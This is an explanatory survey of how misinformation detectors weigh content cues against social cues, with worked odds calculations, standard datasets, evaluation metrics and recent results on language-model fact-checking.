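# Content Cues and Social Cues in Misinformation Detection: When Each Is Available, Sparse or Distorted

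## What a detector judges, and the cues it can use

Misinformation detection uses a computer program, called a detector, to estimate the probability that a given post, article or claim is false or misleading. A platform might attach a warning to every item above 90% and send every item above 20% to a human reviewer. Most detectors learn from examples. A developer supplies thousands of items with the correct answers, training adjusts the program until its probabilities fit those answers, and the developer then tests it on items it has not seen.

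The correct answers come from fact-checkers, mostly journalists who research a claim and publish a verdict. They agree on clear cases. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) used verdicts from six fact-checking organisations to label 126,301 Twitter cascades (a cascade is an original post and all its direct and indirect reshares), and the six never contradicted one another on a rumour that counted as true or false. But fact-checkers tend to choose claims that look suspicious. Of the cascades with a clear verdict in that study, 81% were false. The share of false posts in an ordinary feed is far lower, so a detector trained only on fact-checked items will start out greatly overestimating how likely a post is to be false.

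New verdicts are also getting scarcer. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in early 2025. It may also replace the programme elsewhere with a system in which users write the corrections. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) describes a test of this system in 16 Latin American countries.

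### Misinformation, fake news and rumour

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation shared with intent to deceive. "Fake news" has no settled meaning. *A Survey of Fake News* (Zhou and Zafarani, 2020) offers a broad definition, any false news, and a narrow one, intentionally false news from a news outlet. Definitions that depend on intent are hard to apply in practice. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers judged thousands of posts. The report counts deliberate and innocent falsehoods together because nobody can establish intent from one isolated post.

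A rumour, by contrast, is defined by its lack of verification, and it may turn out to be true. *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2017) adopts the definition "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation". *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks* (Sheikhqoraei, Heshmati and colleagues, 2026) separates rumour detection (whether a post is a rumour) from rumour verification (whether the rumour is true). Its dataset of about 8,000 Persian posts puts true, false and unverified rumours into a single class, so a high score on it does not show that a program can recognise falsehood. Other researchers use "rumour detection" for both tasks, which makes the literature harder to interpret.

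### Content cues and social cues

On 9 November 2016, Eric Tucker, a Twitter user with about 40 followers, posted that paid protesters had come by bus to an anti-Trump demonstration in Austin, Texas. He had not verified the claim, which was false. Within a couple of days, people had shared the story more than 16,000 times on Twitter and 350,000 times on Facebook. Ma and colleagues trace how influential communities and users, including Donald Trump, spread it.

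A content cue is evidence from the item itself, such as its wording, claim or image. Tucker's post makes a claim about buses and payment that a program could check against news reports. A program can also measure the post's style, such as whether the wording is neutral or emotional, vague or specific.

A social cue, also called a "socio-contextual cue" in the literature, is evidence from the context around an item. Account cues include Tucker's 40 followers, as well as an account's age, badge and record of earlier posts. Engagement cues include the 16,000 shares, along with likes, views and comments. Spread cues cover the path, speed and shape of sharing, including the route here from an obscure account through a few very large ones to everybody else.

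Posts with identical content cues can have opposite social cues. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023) shows two posts from the Chinese microblog Weibo that repeat the same rumour about a famous actor's death, word for word. Commenters deny the story under one post and believe it under the other. A detector that reads only the text must give both posts the same probability, but one that also reads the comments may give them different probabilities. Since both posts make the same claim, at least one set of comments is misleading.

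### Absent, sparse and distorted cues

A cue is absent if it has no value when the detector makes its judgement. One second after Tucker published his post, it had no shares or replies, so a detector would have had no engagement or spread to examine, but his follower count was already available.

A sparse cue exists but rests on too few observations to be reliable. If a post has two replies and one expresses doubt, the share of doubting replies is 50%, but that figure is almost meaningless. Most posts have too few replies for such a figure to be reliable. In the political part of FakeNewsNet, a dataset of news articles and the tweets about them (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018), only about 7% of tweets sharing fake articles and 10% of tweets sharing real ones drew any reply. Content can be sparse too, because a four-word caption gives a program little to measure.

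A cue is distorted when someone has manipulated its recorded value to mislead, for example by buying likes or taking over an old account with a respectable history. Writers can also distort text cues by copying the style of a news agency.

A detector can register that a value is missing and count the replies behind a percentage, but bought likes look like any other likes. Waiting helps when a post is too new to have many reactions, but not when someone is buying likes, because they can buy more.

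### The same post under four conditions

The odds that a post is false are the probability that it is false divided by the probability that it is true, so a 10% chance of falsehood means odds of 1 to 9. Each cue multiplies these odds by a factor equal to how many times as often it appears with false posts as with true ones. If a style of wording appears in 30% of false posts and 10% of true ones, its factor is 3.

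Ten percent is a reasonable starting estimate for the share of posts that are misinformation. Science Feedback put the share at about 11% on X, 12% on YouTube, 25% on TikTok and 1% on LinkedIn in October 2025. These figures are weighted by views and cover five contested topics, such as health and the war in Ukraine, so the share across all posts may well be lower.

Suppose the text of a post has a factor of 3 and its social cues, when they are plentiful and honest, a factor of 5. The odds become 1/9 × 3 × 5 = 15/9, which is a probability of 15/24, or 62.5%. The factors are invented for illustration, and only the social one changes from row to row:

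| Social cues | Factor | Odds of falsehood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful and honest | 5 | 15 to 9 | 62.5% |
| Absent | 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Sparse | 1.3 | 3.9 to 9 | about 30% |
| Distorted | 1/5 | 0.6 to 9 | about 6% |

With no social cues the detector falls back on the text and is less sure. With sparse ones it does slightly better, and it can expect to improve. Say that a doubting reply is 1.3 times as common under false posts as under true ones. One such reply gives the factor of 1.3, and six independent ones give 1.3 to the sixth power, or 4.8, which is nearly the full 5. (Real replies copy one another, so in practice it takes more than six.)

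Faked cues are much worse than no cues. They give a result of 6%, which is lower than the 25% from the text alone and even the 10% the calculation started with. A detector that knew the cues were faked could ignore them and return to 25%. It might reasonably go higher if people buy likes for false posts more often than for true ones.

How much this matters depends on how the platform uses the number. If it acts only above 50%, it leaves the post alone in all three bad cases. If it sends everything above 20% to a reviewer, the reviewer sees the post when social cues are absent or sparse, but not when they are faked.

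Multiplying the factors in this way assumes that the cues are independent given the truth. Among false posts, the wording must reveal nothing about the reactions, and the same must hold among true posts. Without that assumption the correct formula is

odds(false | text, social) = odds(false) × P(text | false) / P(text | true) × P(social | false, text) / P(social | true, text)

where the last ratio is the factor for the social cues among posts with the same sort of text. That ratio may well be smaller than 5. Alarming wording attracts shares, so a large number of shares partly repeats what the wording has already revealed. If the shares are worth only a factor of 2 once the wording is known, the answer is 40% and not 62.5%. A detector that learns from both kinds of cue together can in principle pick up this overlap, given enough examples.

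The table also gives each absent cue a factor of exactly 1, which assumes that its absence carries no information. This is about right for likes on a one-second-old post, since every post starts with none, but it is less safe for account history. If accounts without a history were twice as common behind false posts as behind true ones, the missing history would have a factor of 2, and the 25% would again become 40%.

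The little data available on missing replies is inconclusive. *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) found that 8 of 21 claims without replies were false in one standard Twitter dataset, and 9 of 11 in another. The paper relabelled these claims "unverified" for training and excluded them from the test, so its scores don't cover claims without replies.

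### A rule for choosing between the cues

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that a detector should rely mainly on content when social cues are sparse, absent or deliberately distorted, as with new accounts and unverified sources. Under the same rule, social cues matter more when the text is extremely short, lacks meaningful linguistic patterns, or is missing, as in images and memes. The rule appears in the introduction as a reason for studying the two kinds of cue separately. The experiments examine how explanations affect human readers and do not test the rule on detectors.

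The arithmetic partly supports the advice to rely on content alone. When social cues are absent for reasons unrelated to truth, it is correct to give them a factor of 1 and use the text. But the text still contributes only a factor of 3, which is not enough to get back to 62.5%. When social cues are sparse, relying on content alone discards a small factor that would soon have grown. When they are distorted, the advice is sound, but someone must first notice the distortion, and that is most of the difficulty.

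The other half of the rule also has a gap, because it assumes that social cues are available when the text is thin. A meme that a new account posted a minute ago has neither text nor reactions, though its image is also content. The following sections test the rule case by case.

### The standard datasets

Much of the evidence comes from a few public collections:

- FakeNewsNet has two parts. The PolitiFact part holds 432 fake and 624 real political articles, with verdicts from the American fact-checking site of that name. The GossipCop part holds 5,323 fake and 16,817 real celebrity stories. Both come with tweets, replies, likes and user profiles.
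- Twitter15 and Twitter16, in the version by Ma and colleagues, hold 1,490 and 818 tweets with their replies and retweets, in four classes of nearly equal size: true rumour, false rumour, unverified rumour and non-rumour.
- Weibo 16 and Weibo 20 hold 4,664 and 6,068 Chinese posts with comments. About half are false rumours that Weibo's own fact-checking platform debunked.
- LIAR, from Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, holds 12,836 statements of about 18 words each, which PolitiFact editors rated on six levels from "pants on fire" to "true". It gives the speaker's party, job and record, but no likes, shares or replies.

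How researchers built these datasets affects which cues look strong. Shu and colleagues took every real story in the GossipCop part from one outlet, E! Online, so a program can do well there by learning that outlet's style. For Twitter15 and Twitter16, Ma and colleagues kept only popular tweets, and the smallest tree of replies and retweets has 55 posts in one set and 81 in the other. Two of the datasets researchers most often use to study spread therefore contain hardly any posts that spread little. In LIAR, a speaker's record includes the verdict on the statement being judged, so a developer who forgets to subtract it gives the program part of the answer.

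Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) collected 75 datasets and closely examined 45 in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, a simple program could predict the labels far better than chance from the time of posting alone, because true and false items came from different periods. In LIAR, more than a quarter of the claims may be too vague for anyone to judge, even with a web search.

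Developers can expose some of these shortcuts with a chronological split, training the detector on items from one period and testing it on items from another instead of mixing all periods at random. Mu and colleagues did this with a graph neural network, which classifies an item by combining its features with those of the accounts and posts linked to it. On Twitter15, its accuracy fell from 83.8% with a random split to 41.5% when it was trained on older tweets and tested on newer ones. Random guessing scored 24%.

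### Accuracy, F1 and ROC AUC

Accuracy is the share of items the detector labels correctly. It means little unless compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which is 76% on the full GossipCop part (where most stories are real), about 50% on Weibo 16, 25% on Twitter15 and 21% on LIAR. Shu and colleagues report a best accuracy of 72.3% for GossipCop, but the 76% baseline doesn't apply to that result. Their other published figures are consistent only if about half the test items were fake, so they must have tested on a more balanced selection.

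F1 was designed for rare classes. Take 1,000 posts of which 100 are false, and a detector that flags 120 posts, 60 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are false, is 50%. Its recall, the share of false posts that it flags, is 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1 ≈ 0.55

The detector's accuracy is 90%. A program that never flags anything would also get 90%, but its F1 for false posts would be zero. Many studies report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. Both accuracy and F1 are only as reliable as the dataset's labels, and Thibault and colleagues argue that comparing verdicts with those labels is no longer enough to evaluate leading detectors based on language models.

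Accuracy and F1 require a threshold score above which the detector flags a post, but ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots the share of false posts that the detector catches against the share of true posts that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen false post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

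AUC does not depend on how common false posts are, so a detector with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. If 10% of all posts are false, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of true posts, half of the posts it flags are false. At LinkedIn's rate of 1%, only one in twelve flagged posts is false.

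## Cues in the text and the claim

Under Gong and colleagues' rule, a detector should rely on content when social cues fail, but "content" covers three different things. Eric Tucker's post about protesters bused into Austin had a wording style, a claim that someone could check, and a topic with a famous name attached (a protest against Donald Trump). Posts on that topic may be false more often than others in a given dataset or year, but this is an accident of the collection and has no bearing on whether anyone hired those buses.

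### Style

The idea that falsehood has a recognisable style comes from forensic psychology, and Zhou and Zafarani collect the main theories. The Undeutsch hypothesis of 1967 is that a statement based on real experience differs in style and quality from an invented one. Reality monitoring predicts more sensory detail in accounts of real events. Four-factor theory predicts that lies differ from the truth in arousal, emotion, thinking and control of behaviour. Information manipulation theory predicts that deceptive messages often contain far too much or far too little information.

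Psychologists developed these theories for testimony, where the speaker knows whether the story is true. Online, someone may share a false story in good faith and so have no lie to hide, and even people who share true stories usually did not witness the events. So the theories can suggest hypotheses about misinformation, but researchers have to test those hypotheses on actual posts and articles.

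Programs turn the theories into things they can count:

| Attribute | Typical measures |
|---|---|
| Emotion | Positive, negative, angry or anxious words; exclamation marks |
| Informality | Swear words, typing errors, internet slang |
| Subjectivity | Verbs such as "feel" and "believe"; loaded words such as "attack" |
| Certainty | "Always" and "never", or "probably" |
| Specificity | References to times, places and sensations |
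| Quantity and complexity | Number of words; words per sentence |
| Diversity | Share of words that are distinct |

In political news, false articles contained more swearing, more emotional words and a greater variety of verbs than true ones. Zhou and Zafarani warn that these patterns may not hold in other subjects, languages or periods.

Their comparison of methods on the PolitiFact articles in FakeNewsNet suggests that detectors use more than style in this sense. A classifier restricted to theory-based measures labelled 74.5% of articles correctly, while one that counted every word labelled 85.6% correctly. Word counts capture topics and names as well as style, so some of that eleven-point advantage may well come from accidental patterns.

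### Topics and names

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, use a direct test for reliance on names. They replace the people and organisations in a claim with invented ones ("Trump" becomes "Wannetta"), make the same replacements in the evidence, and ask the model again. The relation between claim and evidence is unchanged, so the verdict should be too. Their index is

index = (score before the swap − score after it) × share of verdicts that changed × 100

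If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and 20% of verdicts change, the index is 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2. The index can miss some reliance on names. If the swap corrects as many verdicts as it makes wrong, accuracy stays the same and the index is zero, even if many verdicts change.

### How a fine-tuned language model classifies a post

Fine-tuning means giving a language model extra training on one task. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, describe a typical procedure:

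1. The program inserts the article into a fixed question that asks for a one-word answer, "fake" or "real".
2. The model processes the text and gives a score to every word that could come next.
3. The program keeps only the scores for "fake" and "real", *f* and *r*, and converts them into a probability: P(fake) = e^*f* / (e^*f* + e^*r*). Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%.
4. During training, the program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the article is fake and 1.31 if it is real. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty, article after article.
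5. For a new article, the program repeats the first three steps and reports the probability.

The model does not consult outside sources. Training rewards any pattern that separates the two sets of articles, whether in the style, the claim, the topic or the names.

*MANTIS* (2026) reports results on chronological splits of FakeNewsNet, with the newest fifth of the articles as the test set. Half the test articles are fake, so guessing scores 50%.

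| Detector | Accuracy, PolitiFact | Accuracy, GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no fine-tuning | 72.2% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no fine-tuning | 81.1% | 60.2% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.9% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with the MANTIS method | 93.7% | 78.6% |

When fine-tuned, RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, beats a 2026 model that has not been fine-tuned. The MANTIS method also trains on reworded articles, but ordinary fine-tuning of the same Llama model comes within one point of it in macro F1 on both datasets. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training on labelled examples of the same kind of article.

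On GossipCop, a model may just be learning the style of E! Online, the source of all the real stories. The PolitiFact test has only 90 articles, so each accounts for 1.1 percentage points of the score, and small differences between PolitiFact results mean little.

### How a language model checks a claim

A language model can sometimes judge a claim from memory and common sense. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Rumors on Social Media?*, gave GPT-3.5 a story that Samsung had paid Apple a fine with 20 billion coins in 30 trucks, and it rejected the story as implausible. Most false claims are less absurd, and a model needs evidence to judge them. Current systems search for that evidence.

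The model first has to extract the claim and state it in a sentence that makes sense without the post. For example, it might rewrite "They bused them all in", which is useless as a search query, as "Paid protesters arrived by bus at the anti-Trump demonstration in Austin on 9 November 2016". A post with several claims needs a sentence for each, because some may be true and others false.

Next, the model retrieves evidence by writing search queries and collecting pages. It may break the claim into questions about whether there were buses, who hired them, and whether anyone paid the passengers. It then compares the answers with the claim. Evidence of buses in Austin would support only part of Tucker's story, and the hirer's records might refute the rest.

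The last step is to give the claim a verdict. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes AVeriTeC, a dataset of 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. The four verdicts in AVeriTeC are "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking" and "not enough evidence".

In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) measured how much searching helps. They took corrections that X users wrote in 2025 and other users rated helpful, and turned them into 15,992 separate claims about politics and finance in five languages. The table gives macro F1 on the 3,578 test claims, which are the most recent in each language and subject. Answering "true" every time would score about 39.

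| Model | Immediate answer | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

Search helped all three models, but reasoning without evidence lowered Gemini's score slightly and the scores of two Qwen models by about four points each. The labels also contain errors. The team's fact-check matched them on 90.3% of the claims it examined, so even a perfect detector would probably score well below 100.

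These scores probably overstate how well the models would do on fresh posts. The claims were months old when the models searched, and each already had a correction. The web probably held far more relevant evidence than it had on the first day.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) found much weaker results in an earlier study, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, which tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Standard models without search had a macro F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and web search brought only moderate gains even though PolitiFact's own articles were online. The models were older than Grok-4.3, and they had to choose among six degrees of truth, which is much harder than choosing between true and false.

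When DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mostly had to find the right summary and copy the verdict. This would help catch repeats of claims that fact-checkers have already judged, though the score is little evidence of how well the model judges new ones.

A correct verdict can also rest on poor evidence. The 2025 AVeriTeC competition therefore counted a verdict only if its evidence passed a quality threshold, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025). The winning system scored 0.33 on 1,000 unseen claims, according to *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). *ClaimCheck* lists a system called HerO with 75.2% correct verdicts on an older set of AVeriTeC claims, where only the verdict counted. HerO's successor came second in the 2025 competition with 0.27. The claims and systems differ,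 so the comparison is rough, but the evidence requirement probably accounts for much of the gap.

*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) found a similar mismatch on claims that require several facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave slightly more correct verdicts than OpenAI's o3 (66.5% against 65.0%), but o3 ranked far higher for the quality of the evidence it retrieved.

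### Whether retrieved evidence is a content cue

The claim is a content cue because it is part of the post. A page found through a search engine is best classed separately, as external evidence. It is not a content cue because it is outside the post, and it is usually not a social cue because it does not describe the post's author or reception.

Claim checking can reasonably be counted as content, because the detector needs only the text of the post to start searching. It can therefore check a claim even when social cues are missing, as when the post comes from an unknown account with no followers.

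But external evidence can be absent even when there is plenty of text. If a long, detailed post describes a private meeting, a search may find nothing about it. The detector must also decide which sources of evidence to trust. Sometimes the evidence reintroduces social cues. Singh and colleagues found that Grok-4.3 drew heavily on social platforms, where a search may turn up replies to the post being checked. So when a developer reports that a "content-based" detector works well, it matters a great deal whether the detector could search.

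### Four difficult cases

Emotional wording can lead a detector to mistake a true report for a false one. Gong and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the COVID-19 pandemic has "deeply shaken our world" and spread fear and sorrow. Few people would dispute it, but a style detector might flag the wording. Tahmasebi and colleagues tested for this error by having a language model rewrite news articles in different tones. Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning, had correctly accepted 633 true GossipCop stories in their original form. It called 299 of them fake after a negative rewrite and 81 after a neutral one.

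Some of those 299 may have become less accurate when they were rewritten. An expert checked a small sample of political articles and found that all ten neutral versions had kept their facts, but only seven of ten negative versions had. The difference between 299 and 81 is probably too large for lost accuracy alone to explain. A detector that checks the claim should do better here, because tone does not change the evidence.

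The same experiment produced the opposite error, in which the model accepted false stories written in neutral language. Of the 267 false GossipCop stories it had originally classified correctly, it accepted 128 after a neutral rewrite but only 34 after a negative one. Anyone can exploit this to deceive a style detector by rewriting text to look reliable.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly accepted a report of a 47-vehicle motorway crash because it gave a time, a place and casualty figures and read like a normal accident report. A made-up report could have all these features, so only outside evidence, such as a police statement, could distinguish the two.

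Satire is often literally false, so a claim checker may correctly return "refuted". Whether it is misinformation depends on whether it misleads readers. Datasets often ignore this distinction. The Labeled Unreliable News dataset contains satire, hoaxes and propaganda, and Tahmasebi and colleagues count all three as fake. SheepDog, a detector trained on articles rewritten in various publishers' styles, labelled 90.0% of PolitiFact test articles correctly but only 67.0% of the articles in this dataset. The two collections also differ in ways other than satire, so it is unclear how much of the drop satire explains.

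The publisher's name, an account cue, is often the simplest way to recognize satire. Most readers know that a story from The Onion, a satirical site, is a joke. If someone copies the story without the name, the same words may become misinformation, and neither style analysis nor claim checking can detect the change.

Suppose a post reports an explosion from an hour ago that no other source has mentioned yet. Zhou and Zafarani describe three ways to treat a claim that is missing from a database of facts. It is false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world assumption. Under a compromise, it is false if the database already has a different answer to the same question, and otherwise unknown.

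Under the closed-world assumption, all genuine breaking news would count as false. The compromise is better, but it fails when facts change. If the database lists three deaths from the explosion and the toll has just risen to five, the correct new figure counts as false. Claims about new events should be labelled "unknown" until there is evidence to check them against.

Xu and colleagues tested whether models give that answer. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and 4,392 claims about them, and gave models only the evidence available three days before the event, on the day, or three days after. With the earliest evidence, human reviewers judged 3,698 of the claims undecidable. This fell to 1,598 on the day and 1,489 three days later. About a third of the claims were ambiguous by design, so almost all the claims that would become decidable were decidable by the end of the day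 of the event.

The events were prominent international stories, for which evidence appears quickly. Evidence about a local rumour could take much longer to appear. The time steps are also too coarse to show what happens in the first hour.

With the earliest evidence, Llama 3.3 70B gave the appropriate answer for only 23.7% of claims, because it often chose "real" or "fake" without grounds. Qwen3-32B reached 82.8%, slightly below the 84.2% that always answering "ambiguous" would have scored. Macro F1 is more informative here because it also depends on finding the few claims that were already decidable. GPT-5.2 had the highest macro F1, at 64, compared with about 30 for always answering "ambiguous". So some models can recognise a lack of evidence, but a developer has to include "ambiguous" as an option and check that the models use it.

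### The argument for text as the default

The case for relying on text by default has three premises: text is always present, it carries information about whether a claim is true, and that information remains useful on new topics.

Text cues are sometimes missing or unhelpful, because some posts have little or no text and some long posts contain nothing to check, such as predictions, insults and vague complaints. Every post has some content as soon as it appears, even if only an image, but account cues are available just as early. Content cues are therefore available earlier only than engagement and spread cues.

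The motorway report is a challenge to the second premise because it shows how little style may reveal about a particular claim. Changing "3 deaths" to "30 deaths" makes the report false but leaves its style the same. The best reply is that a detector doesn't need a cue that is right every time. If a certain style is three times as common in false posts, it is worth using, and fine-tuned detectors do beat guessing on articles newer than their training data. So the premise holds on average, as long as the pattern comes from how misinformation is written and not from how the dataset was assembled.

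The third premise is the weakest for style. Mu and colleagues found that accuracy can fall sharply on later rumours. The Llama model from *MANTIS*, fine-tuned on English celebrity news, fell from 78.6% accuracy on GossipCop to 61.3% on Chinese posts about nine topics, where guessing scores 50%. Both language and topic changed, so the result does not isolate the effect of topic, but it suggests that learned style may transfer poorly.

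Claim checking with search works much better on unfamiliar topics, because the model collects new evidence for each claim and does not need to have seen the topic before. Grok-4.3 with search had no special training on the claims from Singh and colleagues, and its macro F1 ranged from 77.0 on French finance to 92.5 on Japanese finance.

However, this reply changes the meaning of "text". Style is available in almost any post of a few sentences, but a detector trained on it may not transfer to new topics. Claim checking transfers well, but it needs external evidence, which may not exist yet. Each of the three premises is plausible for some kind of content cue, but I see no single kind for which all three hold.

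A more defensible default is to check the claim first, give style a small weight when the search finds nothing, and allow "not enough evidence" as an answer. Even this assumes that social cues would not do better when the search finds nothing.

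## Cues from accounts, engagement and spread

When a search finds nothing about a claim, a detector can still examine who posted it and how people reacted. It helps to divide account cues in two here, because the person who shares an article is usually not its publisher. Evidence about the publisher or website is a source cue, which makes four families of social cue:

| Family | What a program measures | When it becomes available | Why it might track truth |
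|---|---|---|---|
| Account cues | Age, followers, badge, activity, earlier shares | With the post for its author, with each share for a sharer | People who have shared falsehoods may do so again |
| Source cues | The publisher's record, political bias, links to other sites | Before publication, if the site is established | The same publishers produce misinformation repeatedly |
| Engagement cues | Likes, views, shares, comments, user flags | From the first reaction | Some readers know the facts and object |
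| Spread cues | Depth, size, speed and route of a cascade | From the first reshare, though a shape needs many | True and false stories may attract different people |

Many detectors examine the account records of everyone who shared a post, as well as those of its author. They cannot examine the sharers' records until people have shared the post, so some account cues arrive as slowly as engagement cues.

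### What the cues measure in practice

Studies disagree on whether older or newer accounts are more likely to share false news. In FakeNewsNet, according to the book chapter *How Social Context Helps*, users who tended to share fake news had registered much earlier than those who tended to share real news. MIT Media Lab's *how lies spread online* reports the opposite for another set of Twitter stories, where people who spread false stories had been on Twitter for less time. They also had fewer followers, posted less and were less likely to have a verified badge. Both results may be right, because the two studies chose their stories and users differently. But a detector trained on FakeNewsNet to treat older accounts as suspicious would make systematic errors on the other collection.

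An account's record of earlier shares is more directly relevant, although it too needs interpretation. A common method labels someone a spreader of misinformation if more than half of their posts concern false claims. Siddique, Bewong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SMSD* that this also catches people who mostly debunk such claims. They instead classify each post as supporting, denying, questioning or neutral towards the claim, and label the user a spreader only if more than half of their posts are supporting. The account cue then depends on how well a program can interpret text.

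*One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* found that 20 websites accounted for about 61% of vaccine tweets that linked to low-credibility sites. The site of the antivaccine group Children's Health Defense alone accounted for about 18%. Source cues are useful here because a short list of sites can cover most of these links. However, the study counted links to unreliable sites, and not every article on such a site is false.

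*Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020) examined 22 popular stories from junk-news sites. Nearly all of them distorted or exaggerated reporting by established outlets rather than inventing facts. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) found that both reliable and unreliable outlets often take stories from dailymail.co.uk and ussanews.com. A publisher's record therefore gives a reasonable first estimate of an article's reliability, but the article itself still needs to be checked.

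A user's flag is the most explicit engagement cue, because the user is reporting the story as false. Its value as evidence depends on how accurate that user is. *How Social Context Helps* describes a model that estimates separately how accurately each user flags false stories and recognises true ones. If someone flags 30% of the false stories they see and 3% of the true ones, their flag multiplies the odds that a story is false by 10. A flag from someone who flags 30% of both leaves the odds unchanged. Waiting for more flags makes the estimate more reliable, but more people see the story in the meantime.

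Spread cues often depend on guesses about who got a story from whom. In *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*, Dou, Shu and colleagues (2021) use two rules to reconstruct a story's route on Twitter. If a sharer follows any earlier sharers, the researchers assume the story came from the most recent one that person follows. Otherwise, they assume it came from the earlier sharer with the most followers. These rules would create a false link for someone who found the story through a search or a friend's email.

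### Comments

A comment is a social cue because someone other than the post's author writes it after the post appears. It is still text, so a program can analyse it with the same tools it uses on the post.

Comments can provide evidence as well as opinions. *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (2019) includes a fake story whose comments respond to particular sentences. If a comment corrects a date or links to a police statement, a detector can check that information as it would any other external evidence. The value of a comment that just calls the story fake depends on how much the commenter knows.

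*FANG* (Nguyen, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how reactions change over time with one false story and one true one. The false story was that a Virginia Republican wanted schools to check children's genitals before they used the bathroom. The true one was that guns had killed 1.1 million people in the United States since John Lennon's murder in 1980.

| Story | Time since publication | Posts | Support | Deny | Comment | Repeat the headline |
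|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | First 3 hours | 38 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 78% |
| False | 3 to 6 hours | 21 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| False | After 6 hours | 31 | 0% | 10% | 14% | 76% |
| True | First 3 hours | 9 | 56% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| True | After 3 hours | 36 | 50% | 0% | 11% | 39% |

Denials rose from 3% to 10%, but this is an increase from one post to two. The difference in support is much larger but hard to interpret. Several people who replied to the false story were disgusted with the Republican Party, so they presumably believed the story. About three quarters of the posts simply repeated the headline, which reveals little about what their authors thought.

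A program has to assign these stances, and it makes mistakes. The one Nguyen and colleagues trained to tell support from denial classified 89% of its test pairs correctly. An 11% error rate is a serious problem when only about one post in ten is a denial.

### From hand-built features to relations

Early detectors used features that researchers had chosen by hand. Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011), in *Information Credibility on Twitter*, collected bursts of activity on Twitter in 2010 and used a program to pick out 747 that concerned news. They measured four groups of features:

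- for messages, such things as length, question marks and emotional words
- for users, account age, followers and number of earlier tweets
- for topics, averages over all the tweets, such as the share containing a link
- for propagation, the size and depth of the tree of retweets.

A decision tree, which classifies an item through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, then labelled 86% of the topics correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. It scored 74% with only text features (including links and hashtags), 73% with only the authors' features, and 76% with only propagation features.

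The correct answers behind these figures came from paid judges rather than fact-checkers, so the figures do not measure how well the program recognised falsehood. The judges read ten tweets about each topic and rated the news as almost certainly true, likely to be false or almost certainly false, or said they couldn't tell. They may well have relied on some of the same features as the program. For example, a lack of links was a strong sign of low credibility in the decision tree, and it could also have made the judges suspicious. The study also found that newer accounts with many followers tended to spread news that the judges believed.

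Hand-built features describe each user or post separately. Shu, Wang and Liu (2017), in *Beyond News Contents*, instead modelled the relations among publishers, articles and users. Their method, TriFN, gives every article and user a position in a shared space and adjusts the positions to meet several goals at once:

1. Articles with similar words should be close together.
2. Users who are friends should be close together.
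3. Credible users should be close to the true articles they shared, and less credible users close to the fake ones.
4. The positions of a publisher's articles should predict its political bias, which comes from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.
5. A simple classifier should be able to separate true from fake articles by position.

For the third goal, each user has a credibility score *c* between 0 and 1. The penalty for a distance *d* between a user and an article they shared is *c* × *d*² if the article is true and (1 − *c*) × *d*² if it is fake. With *c* = 0.9, the penalty is nine times as large for a true article as for a fake one at the same distance, so training moves the user towards the true articles.

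The credibility score is an estimate. The method groups users who behave alike and gives members of large groups low scores, on the theory that unreliable users coordinate. Fans of a band or residents of a flooded town might also behave alike, so the method could give them low scores as if they were part of a disinformation campaign.

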